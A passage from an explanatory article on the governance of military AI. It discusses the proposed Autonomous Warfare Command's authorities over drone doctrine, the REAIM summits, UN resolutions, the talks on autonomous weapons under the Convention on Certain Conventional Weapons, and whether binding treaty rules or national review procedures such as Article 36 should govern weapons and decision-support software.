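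Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", for which Special Operations Command is a precedent. Special Operations Command is a combatant command that also buys some of its own equipment, and U.S. law makes its commander responsible for developing special operations doctrine and tactics. The directive lists that commander alongside the service secretaries for that reason. If Congress copied the arrangement, the Autonomous Warfare Command could buy a drone, write the tactics, techniques and procedures for it, and influence how units use it.

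That would make one commander accountable for the whole update cycle and able to correct a bad procedure in days, but it would also remove a check. At present, when a service writes a poor procedure, a combatant commander who has no stake in defending it may object. A command that revises its own TTPs from its own units' reports, with its own software, could easily drift without anyone outside noticing. Bondar and Mande, who hoped a similar body would take charge of the software that coordinates drones, want doctrine to develop in parallel with the technology. That is sensible, but it makes an outside reviewer more necessary.

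Congress has to authorize a new unified combatant command. The officials planned to discuss the extra authorities with Congress by December 31, and added that without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That wording suggests that Congress had not settled the matter, in the 2027 defense authorization act or elsewhere, when the officials wrote the memo. If Hegseth delegates the authorities, an internal memo may determine who writes doctrine.

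### International proposals

Diplomats have discussed military AI in several overlapping forums, and those with the widest scope have produced the least binding results. The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in 2023 and cover decision support as well as weapons. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

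The Netherlands had also set up a Global Commission of experts to support this work. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, argues for building responsibility into military AI from the design stage onward. The commission can advise governments but has no power over them.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2 to adopt a resolution asking states for their views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This is the UN process in which planning software and doctrine would most naturally come up. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one created no duty to review an update.

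Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further toward rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Its sessions were scheduled for March and late August 2026, with a review conference to consider its work in November. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The mandate covers only weapons, so software that recommends targets is largely outside it if a person approves each target.

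### Binding rules or national procedure

The main disagreement is whether states need new binding rules on human control or should apply existing law through their own procedures. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross have called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The Congressional Research Service reports that a growing number of states and organizations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

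The recent history of Directive 3000.09 gives supporters of a treaty a good argument. A president ordered a rewrite within 90 days, a deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the central standard depends on the word "appropriate". A national procedure depends on the government's willingness to keep and enforce it. A treaty would be harder to change and would give other states grounds to complain.

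The opposing view is that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that each state can best work out how to comply. Technology may also change faster than a treaty can. Verification would be difficult because two identical drones can run different software, and an inspector who sees a person at a screen learns little about how much that person decides. U.S. officials also worry that rivals will not show the same restraint. The Congressional Research Service notes that some defense leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

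The case for at least some binding limits on weapons looks strong, because the people at risk include civilians who have no say in another country's procedures. The case for limits on doctrine is much weaker. Many doctrinal documents are restricted or classified, so outsiders could not check compliance, and no foreign government can judge whether another country's manual still expresses what that country's commanders want. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not affect the ten versions of the river-crossing manual.

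Article 36 could serve as a model for combining the two approaches, because it obliges states to carry out a review but lets them design it. A similar duty for decision-support software could require each armed force to name the person who approves a new version and to record what changed, without dictating its doctrine. States might accept that more readily than limits on the software itself. But many states that have been bound by Article 36 for decades have never shown that they carry out the reviews, and a similar duty could have the same problem.
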